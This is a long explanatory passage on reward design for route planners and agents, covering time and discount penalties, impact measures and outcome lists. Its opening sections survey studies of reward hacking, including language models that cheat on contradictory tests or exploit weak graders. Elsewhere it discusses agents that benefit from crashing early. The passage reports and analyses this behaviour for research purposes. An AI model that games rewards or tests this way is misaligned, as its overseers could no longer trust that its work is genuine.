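| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
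|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, the city or the patient would have been better off if the agent had not been trained. But these runs do not compare agents of different sizes, and the evidence on capability since 2022 is mixed and comes mostly from language models.

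*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported an early result that conflicted with the findings of Pan and colleagues. It trained language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on a learned reward, with a second learned model standing in for the true reward. The larger model gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller model's, and the gap between the learned and true rewards was almost the same for both. The paper notes that this contradicted some other internal findings.

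Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models exploited a flawed reward less often. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that scored the form of the answer, favoured refusals and did not check whether the answer was right. A stronger model, acting as judge, classed 42.6% of responses as exploiting the reward at 2 billion parameters and 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the largest model's responses were worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons.

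Adding the missing term, a check of answers against a reference, helped much more than increasing model size. On the judge's ten-point scale, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut the average loss from 0.98 to 0.64. Adding the check turned the smallest model's loss into a gain of 0.21.

Two other training studies from 2026 differ on the effect of model size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won undeserved credit from a weak grader at similar rates. The results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* are closer to the original finding. With one kind of grader, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest quality but began to decline at about step 130. The 4-billion model began to decline at about step 320, and the two smallest only near the end of the recorded run. With a simpler grader, larger models did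 better throughout. The paper cautions that these curves do not identify a cause.

Tests of finished models are harder to interpret because companies train their models differently. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. More capable models generally did so more often, and GPT-5, the best performer, passed 54% of one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. On an easier set, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

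*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Its thirty tasks range from writing a small text parser to writing an operating system. The agent sees tests of each feature, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. Every model did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, though never zero. The gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, because a weak model that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together will also have a gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

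Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, because a strong model may look well behaved on tasks it can solve without exploiting the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models exploited the reward more often as tasks got harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time but could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks.

*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that the point at which a model starts to exploit the reward depends on its initial tendency to do so, the training recipe, and luck. For example, presenting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse. A researcher who compares model sizes using one run each could easily mistake such effects for an effect of size.

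As of late 2026, Pan and colleagues' finding holds for their tasks but not as a general rule. A more capable agent can usually earn more proxy reward, but whether it earns less true reward depends on the flaw and on what else the extra capability is good for. In the traffic task, the small networks could not find or carry out the trick on the ramp, so larger networks earned less true reward. Larger language models are also better at the intended task, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at working out what the tests are meant to check. None of the studies found a size at which a faulty reward became safe.

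### Rewards written in good faith

Pan and colleagues chose which nine flaws to test, so their result of five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. The reported accidents don't show that rate either, because people seldom write about an omission that made no difference.

Researchers who construct a proxy know the true reward as a number and can test the same flaw on agents of many sizes. OpenAI had no such number for the boat race. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning agent rewarded for what a cheap sensor reports instead of what the agent has cleaned. A standard learning algorithm found two separate ways to exploit the difference. Because the flaw was deliberate, the result is evidence of how readily agents find flaws but doesn't show how often designers make them.

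The choice of true reward can also be arbitrary. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed Pan and colleagues' labels, making the patient's health the true reward and money the faulty proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does the same. By this standard, the controller that Pan and colleagues counted as misaligned was pursuing the right goal. Several groups, including Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, now test their remedies on these same few tasks, so agreement between their papers is weak evidence about other reward functions.

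Constructed proxies may still resemble honest mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A language model writing the reward could do the same. The researchers tested the idea in five environments, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, and every proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy. That includes average velocity on the highway merge, where Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in their own agents. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes and drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so a designer who studied such data would have had no reason to doubt the proxy.

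## Listing the outcomes the reward must count

Designers are less likely to settle on a stand-in such as average speed if they list everything that makes one trip better than another before choosing any measurements or weights.

For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with eight outcomes. The table adds who gains or loses from each one and where the example network counts it.

| Outcome | Who gains or loses | In the network's true reward |
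|---|---|---|
| Progress to the destination | Passengers | 100 for arriving |
| Time spent driving | Passengers, taxi companies | 0.5 per minute |
| Collisions | Passengers, other road users | Assumed equal on all routes |
| Obeying the law | Whoever pays the fines, police and courts, the public | Assumed equal on all routes |
| Fuel | Whoever pays for it | Part of the 0.2 per kilometre |
| Wear on the vehicle | The owner | Part of the 0.2 per kilometre |
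| Passenger experience | Passengers | Part of the 10 per congested stretch |
| Effects on others | Other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, the road authority, anyone affected by pollution | Part of the 10 per congested stretch |

The middle column matters because the people who commission a planner feel only some of its effects. A taxi company will think of fuel and wear unprompted, but residents along the route depend on someone else to mention noise. Knox and colleagues add that who is affected, and how important their interests are, varies by manufacturer and region. A designer may therefore need several reward functions, or one that takes the region into account.

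Existing performance measures are a poor substitute for the list. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this measure covers only two attributes, distance travelled and the number of disengagements. It also improves when cars drive farther for the same number of disengagements. A fleet with one disengagement in every hundred trips would report 1,000 kilometres per disengagement on the Direct route and 6,000 on the Detour.

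Some outcomes on the list are hard to quantify. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. Passenger experience is even vaguer. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten a passenger, and no other outcome on the list would reflect that. Knox and colleagues consider measuring this experience by asking passengers for ratings, which are biased and can be a nuisance, or by checking whether they use the service again.

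### Outcomes and methods

The list should contain outcomes, not methods of achieving them. Knox and colleagues find this advice in two standard textbooks, Sutton and Barto's and Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. Knox and colleagues also give examples of driving reward functions that ignore it by rewarding the agent for staying near the centre of its lane or for not changing lanes. A car that loses reward for changing lanes has an incentive to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably and the next lane is empty.

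In route planning, "arrive sooner" is an outcome, while "stay off motorways" is usually a method. Suppose the Ring is a motorway, and a designer adds a penalty of 15 for using it because it has jammed in the past. On a clear day, the Ring is worth at least 81 points and the Direct route 68. The penalty lowers the Ring's score to 66, so the planner chooses the Direct route through the centre and loses 13 points. Without it, the penalties for time and congestion would have kept cars off the motorway only when it was congested.

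The same words can describe an outcome for someone else. A passenger who is frightened of motorways would prefer to avoid them even if avoiding them saved no time or money. A designer can ask whether anyone would still care about an item if all the other outcomes stayed the same, and class it as a method if nobody would.

### Missing and redundant outcomes

Knox and colleagues give passenger comfort as an example of a missing outcome. A car that earns reward for progress but loses none for an uncomfortable ride may accelerate and brake harshly. Designers can look for such gaps by imagining two trips that match on every listed outcome and asking passengers, residents and drivers whether they would prefer one. Any reason they give may belong on the list.

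Redundancy is the opposite error, in which two terms penalize the same outcome. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, so damage to the car counts twice. Both penalties are needed, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty discourages driving that wears out the brakes. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then removing the repairs part because the repair penalty already covers it.

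Distance, fuel and wear overlap in the same way. Suppose the network's charge of 0.2 per kilometre consists of 0.15 for fuel and 0.05 for wear. If a designer keeps this charge and adds separate terms for fuel and wear, the total charge is 0.4 per kilometre. The Ring then loses its advantage, and both it and the Direct route score 66. Any further overlap, such as a carbon charge on top of a fuel price that already includes a carbon tax, would send the car through the centre.

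Fuel can also overlap with congestion, because stop-and-go traffic burns more of it. If the designer measures fuel directly, the 10 points for a congested stretch should no longer include that extra fuel.

### Whether distance needs its own term

If the reward already penalizes time and fuel use, a designer can check whether it also needs a distance term by comparing two trips that take the same time and burn the same fuel, one of them ten kilometres longer. If nobody minds the extra kilometres, distance should come off the list. If somebody does, it is usually for a more specific reason, such as wear, a toll per kilometre or a higher chance of a crash. The designer can penalize that directly or use distance as a proxy for it, but should not do both.

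The remaining cost may also be too small to affect any choice. To check this, the designer needs a long but fast route, because the time charge already penalises extra distance on most roads. The designer could add a motorway route that is 90 kilometres long, takes 45 minutes and has no congestion. Its true return is 59.5.

| Charges besides traffic | Direct | Ring | Detour | Long motorway | Route chosen |
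|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 70 | 76 | 62.5 | 77.5 | Long motorway |
| Time and fuel | 68.5 | 72.25 | 53.5 | 64 | Ring |
| Time, fuel and wear | 68 | 71 | 50.5 | 59.5 | Ring |

If the reward penalises only time, the planner takes the motorway and loses 11.5 points compared with the Ring. Adding a fuel penalty makes it take the Ring, and adding a wear penalty then changes the scores but not the route. The designer could omit a separate distance term on this map, but a heavy lorry might need one because its wear per kilometre is higher.

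### The car that stops halfway

Even an obvious outcome can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of the route it completes, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. A car that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half of its trips and never sets off on the rest. But the researchers would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work.

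A penalty for time and distance does not distinguish a car that always drives half the way from one that drives the whole way in half its attempts and stays parked in the rest. At a steady speed, both cars average half the minutes and half the kilometres of a full trip.

A reward only for arriving distinguishes the two cars. At 100 points per arrival, the first car averages 0 and the second 50, before any other penalties. But a car gets 0 whether it drops the passenger 200 metres from the door or strands them in the countryside. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is usually worst when it is far from both the start and the destination. If being left halfway were worth −30 and being left 200 metres short were worth 95, the car that always stops halfway would average −30, and stopping just short would lose only 5 points. The right values depend on the passenger's plans. Someone going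 to a chemist's may need urgent medicine or want a snack. A planner seldom has this information, though passengers could choose to mark a trip as important.

### What delivery routes leave out of the plan

For thousands of trips a day, delivery companies have to decide what makes a route good. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to find routing methods that use experienced drivers' knowledge. In *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) describe the contest's data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Entrants had to predict the order in which good drivers would visit a new set of stops.

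Those drivers did not minimise travel time. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) calculated the fastest possible tour for 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality and that had no failed deliveries. The drivers' tours averaged 12,250 seconds of travel, about 23 minutes (12.9%) more than the fastest tours, which averaged 10,853 seconds.

MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* explains that drivers often depart from planned routes because they know which roads are difficult in heavy traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) adds fuel stations, support facilities and narrow streets to the list of considerations. A planner that minimises driving time counts these factors only as far as they affect that time.

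However, the 23 minutes are an imperfect measure of what drivers know. Amazon had proposed a tour to each driver, and Cook and colleagues point out that warehouse sorting and how staff load the vans can also constrain a route. Some of the extra time may be waste.

*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) tried to infer the missing preferences from drivers' routes. Amazon divides each delivery area into small zones, and drivers tended to finish a group of neighbouring zones before moving on. A model that learned only a penalty for travelling between each pair of zones moved between groups 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did. Adding a reward for staying within a group brought the number of moves to within 4% of the drivers' and reduced the error in the predicted routes by about 7%.

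This preference is useful for prediction, but it describes a method rather than an outcome. The study shows that drivers work in blocks but doesn't establish why. If they do it because the parcels are stacked by zone, a reward for working in blocks would be pointless in a van with a different loading system. A designer would still need to find the outcome that explains the habit, such as minutes spent searching for parcels, and add it to the list.

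The contest scored routes by how closely they resembled the drivers' routes. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that this ignored the routes' total cost, one of the industry's main concerns. For one set of stops, the paper compares Amazon's planned route, which took 177 minutes, with the fastest route that kept zones together, which took 172. A third route, similar to Amazon's, took 174.5 minutes, so a planner that counted both resemblance and time could have saved 2.5 of those 5 minutes.

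### Side streets and costs to other people

Navigation apps can serve their users well without accounting for the harm they cause other people. Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people, is near the George Washington Bridge into New York. When the main roads fill up, apps send commuters through its residential streets. In CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*, one resident said it could take her 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway. In the South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*, the police chief said more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of three motorway exits.

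*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes apps that send long-distance traffic down local roads, sometimes for negligible gains, while residents put up with noise and pollution, and local authorities pay for repairs. In the example network's units, each driver who saves three minutes gains 1.5 points. If each passing car does the residents a total of 2 points of harm, 2,000 cars gain 3,000 points and do 4,000 points of harm. A planner that counts only its users' time will choose the side street for all 2,000 trips.

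Leonia closed 60 side streets to non-residents at commuting times and, as KGOU reported, soon faced several lawsuits. Closing a street can keep traffic out even when the navigation apps' objective doesn't count the harm to residents.

Most app-guided traffic stays off side streets, at least in the three Italian cities that Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues simulated in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. They fed routes from commercial navigation services into a traffic simulator and varied the share of drivers who followed them. As that share rose from none to all, traffic moved towards highways and main roads, whose share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. But the researchers requested routes for typical traffic at a given hour, so the simulation could not show how apps react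 to an unexpected jam. The paper also mentions an incident in October 2024 in which drivers avoiding highway queues on Google Maps' advice got stuck in Italian mountain villages.

Google has tested a route planner that accounts for a route's effect on other drivers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten American cities in which Google Maps added a penalty to about 100 congested road segments in each city, switching it on and off from day to day for six months. On days with the penalty, the app steered drivers to alternatives with similar travel times and similar kinds of road. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips, and speeds on the penalized segments rose by about 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%. The results cover speed and fuel, but not whether people living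 beside the alternative roads were better or worse off.

### When the list cannot be complete

A designer can ask drivers, residents or a language model for more outcomes, but some will occur to nobody. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that people may not mention an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they wrongly believe it is impossible. The designer of a route planner might leave out a penalty for driving across a park because it seems obvious that cars stay on roads.

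Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent use its given reward to infer what the person expects, then ask questions to learn more. Another approach is to penalise side effects in general, so the designer does not have to name each one. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the agent's impact on its environment, which requires defining impact.

Relative reachability, a method developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures impact by the situations the agent has put out of reach. It compares the current state x with a baseline state b, which is how things would stand if the agent had done nothing. If R(x, s) is 1 when the agent can get from x to state s and 0 when it cannot, and N is the number of states, the impact is

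d = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

The reward function then subtracts d multiplied by a weight. A more refined version of R also accounts for how long it takes to reach each state. The choice of baseline matters because a comparison with the start of the trip would penalize the agent for changes other people made in the meantime.

Suppose a delivery van can be in 20 places, its parcel is either on board or delivered, and a flower bed is either intact or crushed. This gives 80 states, all of which the van can reach at first. If it drives over the flower bed, it can never again reach the 40 states in which the bed is intact, so d = 40/80 = 0.5. The penalty works even if the designer never mentioned flowers, provided that the agent's model of the world includes them.

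Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be things anyone wants. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each goal after that action and after doing nothing, and it receives a penalty proportional to the average size of the difference. Gains count as well as losses, to discourage the agent from acquiring more power than its task requires. If the auxiliary goals are to reach various distant towns, the van will receive a penalty for filling its tank.

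Neither method replaces a penalty for time or distance. With the simple version of R, a car on the Direct route, the Ring or the Detour can still reach every junction, so d is zero on all three. A planner that penalises only traffic therefore still takes the Detour. The minutes spent driving cannot be recovered, but they do not add to d because they would also have passed if the car had stayed at home.

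The main objection to these penalties is that they also discourage changes people want. If the van cannot take a parcel back once it has delivered it, delivery puts 40 of the 80 states out of reach, so d is 0.5, the same as for crushing the flower bed. With a weight of 300, the penalty for either change is 150 points, so a van that earns 100 for a delivery will keep the parcel on board. With a weight of 20, the penalty is 10 points, and the van will deliver. But 20 minutes are also worth 10 points, so it will cross the flower bed whenever doing so saves more than 20 minutes. Knox and colleagues warn that penalties on impact may share the problems of rewards for methods, because they too can change which behaviour scores highest.

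A designer can exempt the changes that the task requires, such as delivering parcels. The designer still has to write a list, but a shorter one, because they know what the van is for and can only guess at what it might damage.

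## Choosing the form of the time and distance penalties

A designer who has decided to penalize time and distance can do so per decision, per minute or per kilometre. A discount factor or a time limit can also favour early arrival without an explicit penalty. These forms can rank the same routes in opposite orders.

The table applies each form to the road network, where n is the number of junction decisions, t the minutes and d the kilometres. Arrival earns 100 and traffic carries no penalty for now, so the Direct route, which is the quickest and shortest, should score highest.

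| Form | Return | Direct | Ring | Detour | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty of 1 | 100 − n | 88 | 92 | 94 | Detour |
| Discount of 0.95 per decision | 100 × 0.95ⁿ | 54.0 | 66.3 | 73.5 | Detour |
| Time penalty of 0.5 per minute | 100 − 0.5t | 90 | 86 | 62.5 | Direct |
| Discount of 0.99 per minute | 100 × 0.99ᵗ | 81.8 | 75.5 | 47.1 | Direct |
| Distance penalty of 0.2 per kilometre | 100 − 0.2d | 98 | 95 | 88 | Direct |
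| Time limit of 60 minutes | 100 if t ≤ 60, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Direct or Ring |

If the designer restores the charge of 10 for each congested stretch, the planner should choose the Ring. It does under the time penalty, the discount per minute and the time limit, but it chooses the Detour under the other three forms.

### Charging by the decision

A discount of 0.95 per decision multiplies the arrival reward by 0.95 for every road the car takes. The Direct route has twelve junction decisions and the Detour only six, because country roads have few junctions, so the 60-kilometre Detour keeps more of its reward. (The formula for the discounted return given earlier leaves the first reward undiscounted. Using it would raise all three values by about 5% and leave their order unchanged.)

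Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. On that reading, a discount factor of 0.95 per decision means that a trip has a 5% chance of ending at each junction. A planner would be right to avoid junctions if they carried that risk, but in the example the only thing that happens at a junction is a choice of road.

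*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, also notes that a discount factor γ is equivalent to an interest rate of (1/γ) − 1. When γ is 0.95, the rate is 5.3% per decision. Because decisions are much further apart on the Detour, the arrival reward shrinks by about 3% a minute in the city centre and 0.4% a minute in the countryside. Discounting therefore penalises a minute in the centre about seven times as heavily as a minute in the countryside.

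A step penalty has the same flaw. With a penalty of c points per decision, the Detour beats the Direct route by 6c points. If a designer notices the long trips and raises the penalty from 1 to 5, the Detour's lead grows from 6 points to 30.

Step penalties work well when every decision takes the same time. Sutton and Barto describe a reward of −1 for every step before a robot escapes a maze as a common choice, and it makes the robot leave as quickly as possible. A robot that chooses a new speed and direction ten times a second makes 600 decisions a minute, so a penalty of 0.5 per minute becomes about 0.0008 per decision. If an engineer later slows the controller to five decisions a second and keeps the same penalty per decision, the penalty per minute halves.

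### Decisions of unequal length

The general repair is to model the task as a semi-Markov decision process. Researchers call the model of states, actions and rewards used so far a Markov decision process, and it treats every decision as one tick of the clock. The semi-Markov version adds a duration τ to each decision. The duration can be random, and it can depend on the state and the action. Bellman's equation becomes

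V(s) = max over actions of E[R + γ^τ V(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of the current junction, s′ is the next junction, R is the reward collected on the road between them and γ is now a discount per minute. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a time penalty of c per minute simply contributes −cτ to R.

If each of the Detour's six roads takes 12.5 minutes, each one multiplies the arrival reward by 0.99^12.5, or 0.882, and all six together multiply it by 0.471. Each of the Direct route's twelve roads multiplies the reward by 0.983, and all twelve together multiply it by 0.818. These two totals are the table's values for discounting per minute.

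A designer can test a planner for this fault by editing the map. Suppose the designer marks six extra junctions along the Detour, at farm tracks that no driver would take. The Detour now has twelve decisions, so its value at 0.95 per decision drops from 73.5 to 54.0 and the Ring becomes the best route, although no road has changed. Under the semi-Markov equation, the Detour is still worth 47.1, because splitting a road in two doesn't change the total time it takes to drive.

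The program has to record how long each decision took to carry out, and two details of the discounting are easy to get wrong. When durations vary, the program must average the discounted values instead of discounting over the average duration. For example, a road that leads to a reward of 100 might take 10 minutes on half of all days and 75 on the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the correct average value is 68.7, but discounting over the average duration of 42.5 minutes gives 65.2. A penalty that applies for the whole length of a road must also be discounted as it accrues. At the same discount factor, a penalty of 0.5 per minute over 12.5 minutes adds up to about 5.9 instead of 6.25.

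### Penalties, discounts and deadlines

A time penalty makes the agent minimise the average number of minutes, and every minute counts the same whether it comes early or late. The penalty's main weakness is that it leaves out every drawback of distance except time, which is why the long motorway scored better than the Ring in the previous section.

Discounting per minute ranks routes the same way as a time penalty when arrival is the only reward and durations are certain. When durations are uncertain, discounting favours routes with more variable times. Suppose arrival is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.99 per minute. A road that is equally likely to take 10 or 75 minutes is worth 68.7, and a road that always takes 40 minutes is worth 66.9, so the planner takes the unpredictable road although it is slower on average. With a penalty of 0.5 per minute instead, the unpredictable road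 is worth 78.75 and the predictable one 80, so the planner takes the predictable road.

The effective penalty for a minute of delay also depends on how much reward lies ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the first minute of delay loses the agent 1 point if arrival is worth 100 and 10 points if it is worth 1,000. Discounting also shrinks later penalties. A penalty of 10 due in 69 minutes counts as only about 5 now, so an agent that cannot avoid a penalty gains by delaying it.

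A designer who combines a time penalty with a discount penalizes time twice. If the planner has the full true reward, discounted at 0.99 per minute, and the jams are evenly spaced along each route, the Direct route scores about 53 and the Ring about 50. The discount alone therefore makes the planner choose the Direct route, even though the Ring is better under the undiscounted reward. Designers who discount only to help learning should check that the discount doesn't change the ranking of routes.

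A distance penalty makes the agent minimise kilometres, but it doesn't penalise standing still. If the reward penalises traffic and distance but not time, the planner does best to park until the jams clear, as in the earlier example, and then take the Direct route. That scores 98, against 88 for setting off at once on the Detour.

If arrival is the only reward and there is a time limit, the agent maximises its chance of arriving before the deadline. Any limit between 28 and 75 minutes rules out the Detour, but a limit of 90 minutes allows it. The reward still doesn't penalise time used within the limit, so the car can circle a quiet block for any spare minutes. A limit counted in decisions is worse, since a limit of ten decisions would rule out the Direct route and allow the Detour.

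### Adding a constant to every step

Programmers sometimes add a constant to every reward to make all the numbers positive, or subtract the average reward to centre them on zero. Sutton and Barto set exercises on whether this matters. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task with episodes, the undiscounted return becomes

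G′ = G + cT

where T is the number of steps. If episodes differ in length, a positive constant favours long ones and a negative constant favours short ones.

Adding 1 point per decision to the true reward gives the Direct route 80, the Ring 79 and the Detour 56.5, so the Direct route replaces the Ring as the best route. The Ring stays best only if the constant added per decision is between −10.25 and 0.75. Below that range, the Detour is best because it has the fewest decisions.

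A larger positive constant can stop the car from arriving at all. The car loses 8 points in time and distance penalties on each lap of the quiet block. If the block has four junctions and each decision earns an extra 3 points, a lap earns 12 points, for a net gain of 4. In some tasks, the aim is to make the episode last. Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for every step without a failure when a cart has to keep a pole balanced.

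### A grid with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions* shows how much a per-step reward can change behaviour, using a grid four squares wide and three high with a wall in one square. The agent starts at the bottom left. The top-right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Entering either exit ends the episode. The agent receives the same reward r for each step it spends in any other square, and rewards are not discounted. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

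| Reward per step, r | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits and stay in the grid forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk: next to the bad exit, push against a wall until a slip leads away from it |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to the good exit, with a small risk in the squares next to the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to the good exit, even past the bad one |
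| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

The exits are worth +1 and −1 throughout, and only the penalty for each step changes. Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges.

Two of the printed limits are slightly off. Solving Bellman's equation for the grid gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278. The limits of −0.0850, −0.0221 and 0 are correct. At −0.4526, an agent in the bottom right corner does equally well by turning back or by walking up into the bad exit. At −1.6497, an agent in the square to the left of the bad exit does equally well by entering it or by heading for the good exit, two moves away.

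Gao repeats the printed limits but draws the agent in that square heading for the good exit even when the penalty per step exceeds 1.6284. Once the penalty exceeds 1.6497, this is wrong. At r = −2, heading for the good exit returns −3.90 on average, while walking into the bad one returns −3.57. The good exit's reward is 2 points higher, but the penalties for the extra steps needed to reach it add up to more than that.

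In *MDP*, Hahsler programs the same grid with r = −0.04 but does not apply this penalty to the move that enters an exit. This raises the value of the starting square from 0.705 to 0.745, and the values of the other squares by the same 0.04. The best policy does not change, because every episode that ends at an exit gains the same amount. Adding a constant once per episode is therefore harmless here, unlike adding one at every step.

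The grid also shows why the state must include the time remaining when an agent has a time limit. Two squares to the right of the start, an agent with three steps left must go up past the bad exit to have any chance of reaching the good one. With 100 steps left, it has time to go left and take the safe way round. The best action from the same square therefore depends on how many steps are left.

### Ending an episode by failing

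An agent that pays for every minute can save money by ending the episode, and failure may be the quickest way to end it. Let A be the reward for arriving, F the reward for failing and c the charge per minute. If the agent can fail immediately, failing beats a trip of t minutes when

F > A − ct, or t > (A − F)/c

Suppose a crash ends the trip and the designer has set no penalty for it, so F = 0. With A = 100 and c = 0.5, crashing at the start scores higher than completing the trip only if the trip would take more than 200 minutes. With c = 5, the threshold drops to 20 minutes. Driving the Ring then scores 100 − 140 = −40, while crashing at the start scores 0. A crash penalty of 50 would raise the threshold to 30 minutes, just above the 28 minutes the Ring takes, so driving it would score higher than crashing.

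The danger is greater early in training, when the agent has rarely or never reached its destination and has mostly experienced penalties. In one of Hahsler's simulations, a randomly chosen policy scored −4 in all 1,000 runs because it used all 100 allowed moves, each with a penalty of 0.04. Walking straight from the start into the bad exit returns about −1.1 if no move slips. An agent that had tried only these two policies would learn to head straight for the bad exit.

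One fix is to apply the time penalty for the full time limit to every failed trip. With a limit of 180 minutes and a penalty of 0.5 points per minute, every trip that does not arrive loses 90 points, so failing early does not reduce the time penalty. A crash still needs a separate penalty for the harm it does. If passengers would rather cancel than spend four hours in a car, the designer can add cancelling as an action with its own value, so that the agent does not have to crash to end the trip.

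When arrival is the only reward, a discount does not create an incentive to crash early. At a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a 100-point arrival reward is still worth about 9 points after 240 minutes, while a crash with no penalty scores 0. With a penalty of 0.5 per minute instead of the discount, the same trip scores −20, so an early crash would score higher.

### Time penalties in recent navigation systems

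Robot navigation papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they penalize time. Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a series of goals that can change while it is moving. Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to find objects in simulated buildings by sight and sound. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, trained robots to travel along pavements without hitting obstacles or pedestrians. All three systems use a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

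| System | Time penalty per step | Reward for success | Stated purpose of the penalty or its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Constant, size not given | Bonus, size not given | To encourage efficiency and discourage idling and needless detours |
| Liu and colleagues, one target | 0.02 for each of two agents | 20 | Described only as a time penalty |
| Liu and colleagues, largest building | 0.002 for the team | Rescaled for this building | Reduced to make exploring cheaper |
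| He and colleagues | None | 2,000 | None |

Liang and colleagues count the time penalty among the four kinds of reward term that affect navigation most, along with the terms for progress, exploration and collisions. But their published comparisons don't remove the time penalty on its own, so they don't show how much it contributes. They also note that the penalty may not keep the robot out of dead ends. The robot earns reward whenever it gets closer to the goal than before, which can draw it towards a dead end. The time penalty makes this less attractive, but the robot may still take the nearby reward because later rewards are uncertain and discounted.

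Their robot chooses a new velocity at every step, so counting steps is a reasonable way to count time. Their evaluation uses distance instead, scoring each successful trip as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The Direct route would score 1, the Ring 0.4 and the Detour 0.17, although the Ring has the highest true return. A designer who used this score to compare route planners could reject the best one.

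In the other two systems, discounting gives the agents a stronger incentive to hurry than any explicit penalty does. In Liu and colleagues' tasks with one target, delaying a success by one step loses the pair 0.04 in time penalties and 0.2, or 1% of the success reward, through discounting. Removing the penalty would therefore reduce the loss from delay by only about a sixth. The system of He and colleagues has no time penalty, but one step of delay loses 1% of 2,000, or 20 points.

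He and colleagues' reward has no time penalty, and adding one could also give robots a reason to end an episode early. A robot loses 200 points for a collision and 10 for leaving the walkable area, and either event ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a time penalty of more than 0.1 per step would add up to more than 10 points for a robot that wandered forever. A robot far from its goal and with no prospect of arriving could then do better by stepping off the pavement.

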